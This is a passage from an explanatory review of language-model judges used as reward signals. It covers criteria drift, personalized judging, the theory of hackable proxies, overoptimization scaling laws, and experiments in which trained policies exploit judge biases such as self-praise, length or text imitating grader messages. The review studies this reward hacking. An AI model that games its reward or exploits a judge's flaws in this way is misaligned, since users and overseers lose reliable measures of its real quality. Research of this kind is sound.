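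The same judge can also change when its developer updates it. Yang and colleagues found that large drops in performance after model updates were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this. A user who relies on a judge's defaults should therefore use one version of the model throughout training.

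Stating every requirement didn't work well for the models that wrote text, because they followed each one less reliably as the list grew. A judge has an easier job because it can check one requirement at a time. In Yang and colleagues' study, language models checked outputs this way and agreed with people 95.6% of the time on a sample. Checking a concrete requirement seems much easier than knowing which requirements a user has.

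### Three meanings of "the user"

Whether a default is right depends on whose objective the judge should represent. In the negotiation, "the user" could mean the new hire, the average person asked to rate the transcripts, or the manager who wrote the company's negotiating policy, and these three may want different things.

Most preference training aims at the average rater. As Liu and colleagues explain, the standard method fits a single hidden reward to comparisons from people whose preferences differ. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the deal where Alice gives up the hat and 30% prefer the hard bargain. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the friendlier deal a lead of about 0.85 points, and a policy trained on these scores will lean toward it for everyone, including the 30%. If the raters split evenly, the two deals get equal scores, as they would if every rater were indifferent, so the scores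 don't show that people strongly disagree. Human raters' preference for the AI-feedback policies described earlier over their starting models was also an average over raters.

The labeler has to interpret a written principle without help from the person who wrote it. In Constitutional AI, one version of the question to the labeler was which response "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, object that these virtues can conflict. A polite person might not mention an error that an ethical person would point out, so the labeler has to decide which virtue matters more. They also object that if both responses are harmful, choosing the less harmful one still rewards a harmful response.

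Human labels have the same problem. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote an earlier Anthropic paper whose researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The resulting labels reflect the crowdworkers' interpretations at least as much as the researchers' intentions. The criticism of vague principles seems right to me, but no one could write a principle detailed enough to settle every conflict without foreseeing them all.

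Evaluations sometimes use other people's guesses about what a user wants in place of the user's own judgment. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students chose the response that better suited a user with a given profile. A language model judge agreed with their majority choice in 90.14% of cases. But the students worked from the same kind of description as the judge, and the people described didn't take part. The result is good evidence that a judge can make the same guesses about a user as other people would, but it doesn't show whether those guesses are right.

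### Judging for one person

In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), rewriting prompts to suit particular users often changed which of two models the judges preferred, while neutral paraphrases mostly didn't. The judges gave the same label for 77% of the personalized comparisons, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. Kappa can be low despite high agreement if one model wins most of the time, so 0.34 may understate how well the judges agreed.

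*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge can predict what a specific person would choose. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 comparisons of chatbot answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. They could prefer either answer or choose "neutral". Afterwards they watched replays of their work and explained their decisions aloud. Four language models then predicted each annotator's choices on 60 other pairs.

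Random guessing would be right a third of the time. With no information about the annotator, the models averaged 45.2% on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58.1% and 55.8% in the setup that He and colleagues recommend, which gives the model eight of the annotator's past choices with the spoken explanations. Explanations helped more than choices alone, as they had with GPT-3. Records of what the annotators clicked on and how long they spent reading made the predictions worse on average.

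These gains are smaller than they look. The personalized judge did not significantly beat a rule that always guesses the annotator's most frequent choice. On the roughly one in five pairs where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judge was right about 36% of the time. Random guessing would be right on a third of these pairs, though He and colleagues point out that a judge that only predicts the majority would get none of them right. Annotators who often disagreed with others need personalization most, but their choices were the hardest to predict.

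No annotator judged the same pair twice, so it's unknown how often they would repeat their own choices. If they would do so only 70% of the time, 58% would be fairly good. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared, and current ones may do better.

A benchmark with newer models suggests where the difficulty lies. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, used 2,830 questions from people whose personal criteria for a good answer were available. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed the person's criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Reward models and language model judges then had to pick the first. The results for three of the judges were:

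| Judge and information | Correct choices across three topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, question only | 65–71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, question only | 67–74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, question only | 72–76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with the person's profile and criteria | 98–99% |

One might expect a judge with no information about the person to score 50%. Ma, Gao and colleagues attribute the higher scores to overlap between personal and general standards. For example, one person's criteria included communicating with a supervisor, which ordinary professional etiquette also favors. Judges may also have gotten some pairs right by choosing the better answer overall, since human raters gave the answers that met the criteria about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6.

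The most useful finding is that the judges could apply a person's criteria but had trouble working them out from past behavior. Adding a person's earlier posts to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn those posts into criteria first restored accuracy, and often raised it above the level without a profile.

The 98–99% figure is inflated because the answers were written to meet or avoid exactly the criteria the judge saw. Real negotiations would be less clear-cut. Still, the new hire would probably help a judge more by writing "Bob should get at least half his points" than by giving it a folder of old negotiations. For the same reason, it makes sense that Blair and colleagues interviewed users to draw out their preferences.

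### Criteria that change once people see the outputs

Even a user who tries to write down every criterion may not know them all yet. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied people who graded a language model's outputs in order to build automatic checks. Five of them added new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted old criteria as they graded more. Two participants first wanted all the entities in a response to be proper nouns, then decided that most would do. The researchers call this *criteria drift*, and say that people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are.

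In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), 15 practitioners also revised their instructions to a judge while using it. Some made their criteria more precise and others broader, so it would be hard to correct for these changes in advance, say by making every first draft a little stricter.

Not every revision brings the prompt closer to the user's real objective. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether people are changing their criteria or only reacting to the particular outputs they see. Someone who relaxes a criterion because no output meets it may have learned that it was too strict, or may just have settled for less. The revised prompt alone doesn't show which happened.

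People's standards can also change while their criteria stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and the researchers fitted a language model evaluator to the first-wave ratings. To find out whether later ideas were better, the researchers corrected for changes in the raters. If someone's rating of a control idea rose from 5 to 6, the researchers subtracted one point from that person's second-wave ratings of AI ideas. A judge fitted to the first wave would keep scoring by the old standard.

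Reinforcement learning makes all this harder because training changes the agent's outputs. The new hire writes the prompt after reading negotiations by an untrained agent, which probably never pretends to want the hat so that it can "concede" it later. If training makes this trick common, the new hire may object to it, but the judge will keep approving it under the old prompt. Users of Text2Reward could comment between training runs, but a user whose judge scores thousands of episodes from a fixed prompt has no such chance unless someone rechecks the judge's labels during training.

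### When calibration doesn't carry over

One safeguard is to compare the judge with human labels and adjust its prompt until they agree. Wahi did this with a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories, the judge gave exactly the same score as the human reviewers 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched the reference scores only 51.9% of the time.

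This was prompt optimization, in which a program rewrote the judge's instructions and kept the versions that scored well. No policy trained on the judge's ratings through reinforcement learning, so the case can't show how a policy would exploit the judge. It does show how misleading a good result on the tuning cases can be.

The judge matched 12 of 15 directories and then 28 of 54. If the 54 include the original 15 and the judge still matched 12 of those, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Even without any tuning, 12 of 15 would be weak evidence, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%.

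The source of the labels also changed. Senior engineers had scored only 15 directories, and a language model, tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, scored the other 39. Some of the drop may therefore reflect disagreement between two models rather than a failure to match people on new code. Wahi acknowledges this weakness and says the alternative was no benchmark at all.

Wahi tried more detailed instructions over four rounds, with tighter definitions, score limits for known defects and extra reasoning steps, but none beat the original 46.3% agreement on the full set. Agreement improved only when the judge had to give its reasons before its score, rising from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is a difference of five directories, so the result needs replication, but the change is easy to try.

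Tuning on more cases may carry over better to new ones. On a suite of 100 contracts, Wahi's system improved the prompt of the agent being judged, and the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. The gain on the held-back cases amounts to only two contracts. A user who adjusts a judge's prompt on a handful of negotiations should at least keep some labeled ones out of the tuning.

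## How a proxy reward parts from the objective under optimization

A judge that scores existing negotiations accurately can still misjudge the new ones that training produces. *Drift* is the widening gap between the proxy reward and the true reward as training proceeds. If the judge's average score for Alice rises from 5 to 9 while the true reward rises from 5 to 7, there is drift, but the user still has a better negotiator. If the true reward instead falls to 4, this is *reward hacking*, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls.

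### Bias, noise and the highest score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum of three terms:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon.$$

The bias $B$ is what the judge adds or subtracts for features that don't make the answer better, such as length or a flattering tone. The noise $\epsilon$ is error without a pattern that a policy could learn. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when, over training time $t$,

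$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B] > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}] \le 0.$$

Suppose a judge with a weakness for long answers scores these five:

| Answer | True reward | Bias | Noise | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and short | 8 | 0 | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| B: mostly correct, some padding | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8.0 |
| C: half right and long | 5 | 3 | +0.5 | **8.5** |
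| D: mostly wrong and very long | 3 | 4 | −1 | 6.0 |
| E: wrong and short | 2 | 0 | +1 | 3.0 |

The judge picks C. C's true reward of 5 is the average of the five answers, so a random pick would have been as good for the user on average. C's bias of 3 is almost twice the average of 1.6. Without the bias, the judge would pick A despite the noise.

This judge looks decent over all five answers. Its scores correlate at 0.77 with the true reward, largely because it ranks E last. A policy trained on these scores would first stop writing answers like E, which helps the user. But once the policy writes only answers like A, B and C, the correlation among those answers is −0.98, and further training replaces short correct answers with long ones that are half right.

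Noise alone doesn't do this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy that equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward of an answer with score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

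If the noise varies as much as the quality does, answers that score 4 points above the mean are really 2 points better on average, and answers that score 8 points above it are 4 points better. The gap between score and true quality grows, which counts as drift, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. If the noise includes occasional huge errors, however, the highest scores could come mostly from those errors.

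The decomposition mostly just labels errors, since any systematic error can be counted in $B$. For example, Wang, Tian and colleagues describe an evaluator that gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, which the equation represents as a large bias for the fabricated argument. The equation doesn't help find that bias, because the true reward is unobservable and a real judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore study judges to which they have added one known bias.

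### When a proxy can prefer the worse policy

One might hope to find a proxy that is cruder than the true reward but still safe to maximize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed that such proxies rarely exist. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

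$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

and *unhackable* otherwise. If one function is the proxy and the other the true reward, a hackable pair means that a switch from one policy to another could raise the first and lower the second.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the user. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never makes the user worse off. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less to the user, so the proxy and the user's reward form a hackable pair.

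But even the two-room proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, so its proxy and true rewards both average 0.5. Another robot always cleans just the kitchen, for a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The first robot scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

The main theorem generalizes this. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it, meaning that they rank its policies in the same order. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it in action probabilities.

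A policy's value under the proxy can rise while its value under the objective falls, because each value is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Unless the two sums rank all policies the same way, some change in these frequencies raises one and lowers the other. If the set of policies is open, there is always room for a small step in that direction.

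The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It covers the set of all policies that choose actions based only on the current state. It also covers the set of policies whose proxy reward is within any fixed margin of the best, so ruling out low-scoring policies doesn't help. With a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed cleaning plans, a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward always exists, although a user would still have to find it.

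It's less clear what the theorem means for a particular neural network. Even a very large network has far fewer weights than it would need to set every probability in every possible text independently. The policies it can represent therefore probably don't contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues give one example of an infinite set without an open subset where a useful unhackable proxy exists, and another where none does.

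The theorem proves that the two rewards disagree on some pair of policies, but it assumes nothing about the path training takes, so it also doesn't show that training will find the bad policy, especially if training is short. The definition of hackability includes harmless disagreements, where a behavior has a low proxy reward but would be very good for the user. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and leave limited optimization to future work. They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which is stronger than the theorem supports. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, and apparently not in the other four.

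### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimized against a proxy before the proxy stops tracking the objective. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then tracked the gold reward as they optimized against the proxies, using both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n selection*, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected.

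They plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. These formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the improvement over the starting policy, so $R(0) = 0$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4 and choosing among 60,000 gives about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to data already collected.

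To see the shape of the second formula, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$:

| $d$ | KL divergence | True reward above the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | **1.79** |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The true reward peaks where the slope of the curve, $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, reaches zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$. It falls back to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta} = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$, and beyond that the user would have been better off without training. The proxy score rises throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$ once training is well under way.

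In this example, more than half of the gain comes in the first twentieth of the KL distance to the peak. But Gao and colleagues say the formula probably doesn't hold at the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxy reward models helped a lot. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to about 10.3 and raises the gold reward there from 1.79 to 3.1. More labels also helped, once there were at least about 2,000 comparisons, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out this gap. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked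 at about the same distance.

A given $d$ corresponds to different amounts of improvement under different training methods. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n selection does for the same improvement. KL divergence measures only the size of the change, and a small change can have more effect than a large one if it is well aimed. The 4.5 in this example is therefore not a general stopping point, since choosing one for a training run would require constants from the same proxy and training method.

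Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, but not at the lengths a trained policy produces. They didn't expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that are. Current policies are far more capable, so this warning matters more now than in 2022.

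These curves were fitted to learned reward models, and a language model prompted to score answers may make different mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the second formula on methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The study used GPT-4's comparisons of answers only to measure quality, not to train the policies.

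Wang, Hao and colleagues trained policies on a prompted judge's scores, adding one bias to the judge in each run. In six of eight settings, the proxy reward kept climbing while the score from the same judge without the added bias fell or leveled off. This is the pattern expected from the curves, but it doesn't show how soon performance on the objective would peak when training with an ordinary judge.

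### A correlation that breaks down

Skalse and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish between a sensible proxy and a terrible one, since nearly every proxy is hackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it works on the behavior they have in mind. They formalize this with a *base policy* $\pi_0$, typically the policy before training. A proxy $\tilde{R}$ is *r-correlated* with the true reward $R$ if

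$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - \tilde{m}}{\tilde{\sigma}} \cdot \frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0,$$

where $\tilde{m}$ and $m$ are the averages of the two rewards over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, and $\tilde{\sigma}$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimized for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

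This definition excludes two cases that would be odd to include. An agent trained on the exact opposite of the true reward will do badly, but that reward was never a reasonable proxy. If training leads to a mediocre improvement, the proxy may be disappointing, but the user is still better off. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

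In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is based on total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data from ordinary driving would not have revealed the problem.

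They found the same pattern in four other environments. In each one, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy without restrictions made the true reward worse:

| Environment | True reward, base policy | After training on the proxy | After training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
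| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

These results show that a positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards at the start does little to prevent reward hacking. They don't show how common reward hacking is, because most of the environments were already known examples of it. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the last chatbot result because its "true" reward was a larger reward model, which they found a policy could also hack with enough optimization. This is a problem for any experiment that uses a model as its gold standard.

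The definitions differ on when hacking begins. On the example curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it begins at a $d$ of about 4.5 by Wang, Hao and colleagues' definition, where the true reward stops improving. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, it begins only at about 12.2, where the policy becomes worse than it was before training. The earlier point is more useful for deciding when to stop training. The later one is easier to apply if the user only wants to know whether training was worthwhile, but it depends on the base policy, because a bad base policy is easy to improve on.

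The correlation is also averaged over the base policy's behavior, so rare behavior has little effect on it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the proxy and true rewards can differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. They train against the worst reward that fits the known correlation, while Laidlaw and colleagues penalize policies that move too far from the base policy's behavior.

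### A simple proxy that kept working

A crude proxy doesn't always fail within a normal training run. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) tried "reverse reward engineering", which means building a reward from a few simple features so that it keeps rising together with the score from a gold-standard reward model. Their gold standard was Starling-RM-34B, an open reward model trained on AI feedback. They trained 7-billion-parameter models for up to 5,000 steps and compared the two rewards every 500 steps on 805 prompts.

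The first reward was length alone, at one point per hundred words. The second multiplied this by the share of three-word sequences that occur only once, which penalizes repetition, and the third also multiplied by a measure of the answer's relevance to the question. Because the terms are multiplied, padding an answer can lower its reward. A 200-word answer with 90% unique sequences and a relevance of 0.8 has a reward of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. Padding it to 400 words might reduce the unique share to 60% and the relevance to 0.4, for a reward of 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96.

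For questions with a definite answer, the final version drops the reward for length and instead measures how close the answer is to a reference answer. It keeps the repetition penalty. GPT-4 sorted the questions into those with a definite answer and those without.

The table shows the rank correlation between proxy and gold reward over the course of training, where 1 means they always rise and fall together. The training datasets are Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm.

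| Proxy | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Different rewards for the two question types | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When length alone was the reward, the gold reward improved for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. Kim and Seo note that an earlier study, which had found length to be an effective reward, trained for at most 400 steps. Its training would have ended while the gold reward was still rising.

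The final proxy showed no such decline, even though it ranks individual answers poorly. On RewardBench, which presents pairs of answers, it scored the better answer higher 59.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the gold standard. It probably avoided the decline because the easiest ways to increase one of its factors, such as repeating text, reduce another.

This doesn't contradict Skalse and colleagues, since a hackable proxy can still work well along the path that training happens to take. It's also a favorable case, because Kim and Seo added features until the gold reward stopped falling, and so designed the proxy around this particular gold standard. They looked only at general helpfulness, and the features might fail for safety or reasoning.

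The gold standard is also flawed. On AlpacaFarm, a policy trained directly on it won more comparisons than the policy trained on the final proxy (44.0% against 37.2%). But the first policy's score on a separate set of language tasks fell from 34.9 to 17.3, while the second's stayed at 34.9. Training on a proxy that matched this gold standard perfectly would presumably have caused the same drop.

Kim and Seo also trained two other models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, for 10,000 steps. The gold reward often fluctuated, and it leveled off after about 5,000 steps for the smaller model and about 2,000 for the larger. This could mean that the proxy could not improve the models any further, or that the gold reward was near its peak and would have fallen with more training.

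## Which flaws in a judge a policy exploits

A policy in training learns to exploit only a few of its judge's mistakes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer through 33 training runs with seven different judges. The worthless answers spread through the policy's output in only 14 of the 462 combinations of answer type and run.

A policy learns to exploit a judge's flaw only if it at least occasionally produces answers that trigger the flaw and the judge scores those answers above competing ones. For example, if a judge gives extra credit for rhyme, a policy that never rhymes won't learn to exploit it. Researchers have studied this by adding a bias to a judge and by making a policy more likely to trigger flaws the judge already has.

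### One known bias at a time

To add one known bias to a judge, as described earlier, Wang, Hao and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL. One copy of the language model Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against a rubric. A second copy only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The reward for training is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1, $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the feature gets 0.9, so it beats a plain answer with a clean score of 0.8.

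The four features were particular words, a particular layout, a warm closing phrase, and self-praise. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following detailed instructions) and HealthBench. Pairing each feature with each task set gave eight settings.

Hacking begins, by their definition, at the first step where the biased score is clearly above the clean one on average and the feature appears in a sizable share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often, and they also used these dates to test an automatic detector. The six settings that led to hacking did so at very different times:

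| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing | not given | no hacking |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |
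| HealthBench | Layout | not given | no hacking |

The bonus was the same size in every row, but the policy took seven times as long to exploit the slowest bias as the fastest. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect the two runs without hacking were too short, because the policy rarely produced those features on those tasks.

### Features that accompany good answers

The odds ratio in the table measures how often a feature accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An answer counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5. Suppose 10% of the good answers praise themselves and 17% of the bad ones do. Then

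$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{0.10/0.90}{0.17/0.83} \approx 0.54.$$

A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and bad answers, and a ratio below 1 means it's more common in bad ones.

GRPO reinforces every feature of an answer that scores above its group's average, including features that didn't affect the score. If good answers often contain a feature that the judge wrongly rewards, the policy produces it more often as it learns the task, and the judge's bonus speeds this up. If the feature mostly appears in bad answers, the bonus first has to make up for their lower quality. Self-praise had the lowest odds ratios, and the policy began hacking it latest.

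Within each task, a lower ratio always went with a later start. The relationship looks shaky between tasks. With a bonus of 1.0, the layout bias on VerInstruct had a ratio of 0.95 and began at step 262, while the word bias on HealthBench had a lower ratio, 0.87, but began earlier, at step 70. The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 0.3. Wang, Hao and colleagues, who repeated two of the settings with these bonuses, nevertheless say that the relationship held at every bonus size. The evidence for the relationship is therefore the ordering of three biases within each of two tasks, which is suggestive but could easily be luck.

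The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common the feature is. If only one answer in 10,000 ends with a warm closing, the ratio could be 1 and the policy might still never collect enough bonuses to learn from them. The team gives this explanation for the two settings without hacking.

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking start earlier, but by less than one might expect. The start moved from step 133 to step 70 for the word bias on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for the layout bias on VerInstruct.

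Once hacking began, its speed seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words, the closing and the self-praise in 95–100% of attempts, but the layout in only 66%. The layout's share took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The share for the word bias on HealthBench grew from 20% to 60% in under 30 steps.

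### What the biases cost

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested the trained policies without the bonus:

| Training reward | HealthBench, after training on HealthBench | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean judge | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for warm closing | 43.2 | no hacking |
| Bonus for layout | no hacking | 27.3 |
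| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

IFBench is another test of instruction following. All six biases reduced the benefit of training. On HealthBench, the bonuses for words and warm closings left the policy slightly better than it was before training, so these runs wouldn't count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The bonus for self-praise made the policy clearly worse and left it 11.3 points below the one trained with the clean judge.

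Self-praise took the longest to exploit but did the most damage in both columns, so a flaw can be harmful even if a policy is slow to exploit it. Self-praise may have done the most damage because it accompanied bad answers from the start, so rewarding it also rewarded whatever else was wrong with them.

Evaluation by another language model could miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained policy and 8.5 for the policy trained with the clean judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the evaluator shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to satisfy.

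Two members of the team scored answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. That difference is small next to a bonus of 0.5, but a policy could still exploit the clean judge's biases, as it could with any model used as a gold standard.

### Exposure: how often a flaw earns a reward

In CHERRL, an answer with the feature almost always gets the bonus. Real flaws are less consistent, and a judge may accept a worthless answer to one question and reject the same answer to the next.

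Lyu and colleagues studied judges that check a mathematical answer against a reference answer. Some of these judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone symbol, a bare claim to be correct, the opening words of a solution with nothing after them, or text that imitates a message from the grading system. Lyu and colleagues took 13 of their 14 kinds of non-mathematical answer from an earlier study of such judges.

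They tested each judge on 471 problems to find its *false-positive rate* for each kind, which is the share of problems on which it accepts that worthless answer. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy for each set of training problems, to find how often it produces each kind. A kind's *exposure* combines the two:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in these experiments), $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that are of this kind, and FPR is the false-positive rate. It is the number of rewards the kind can expect to collect per step at the start of training. For example, take two kinds with made-up rates:

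| Kind of answer | Share of the policy's answers | False-positive rate | Produced per step | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim to be correct | 0.5% | 90% | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| Lone symbol | 2% | 50% | 5.12 | **2.56** |

The policy should learn the lone symbol first, because it receives more than twice as many rewards per step as the bare claim. A test of the judge alone would make the bare claim look most worrying. As the lone symbol becomes more common, it receives still more rewards and displaces other kinds of answer.

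### Testing the prediction

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced such answers by itself. Lyu and colleagues found 19 among 174,760. Exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted all 19.

They therefore planted the flaws before the reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with worthless ones. Each kind of worthless answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies, so the same kind was rare in one policy and common in another, while the judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same. This let them separate the effect of frequency from the effect of the judge.

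They recorded every exposure in advance and trained each policy for 300 GRPO steps. They counted a kind of flaw as exploited if its share of test answers that were wrong but accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

In 12 runs, the policy exploited a flaw in the judge. In all 12, the first kind it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the kind's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy produced it. That kind had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and was the kind produced most often in only two. In five runs it ranked first on neither measure. The policy exploited no kind with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs.

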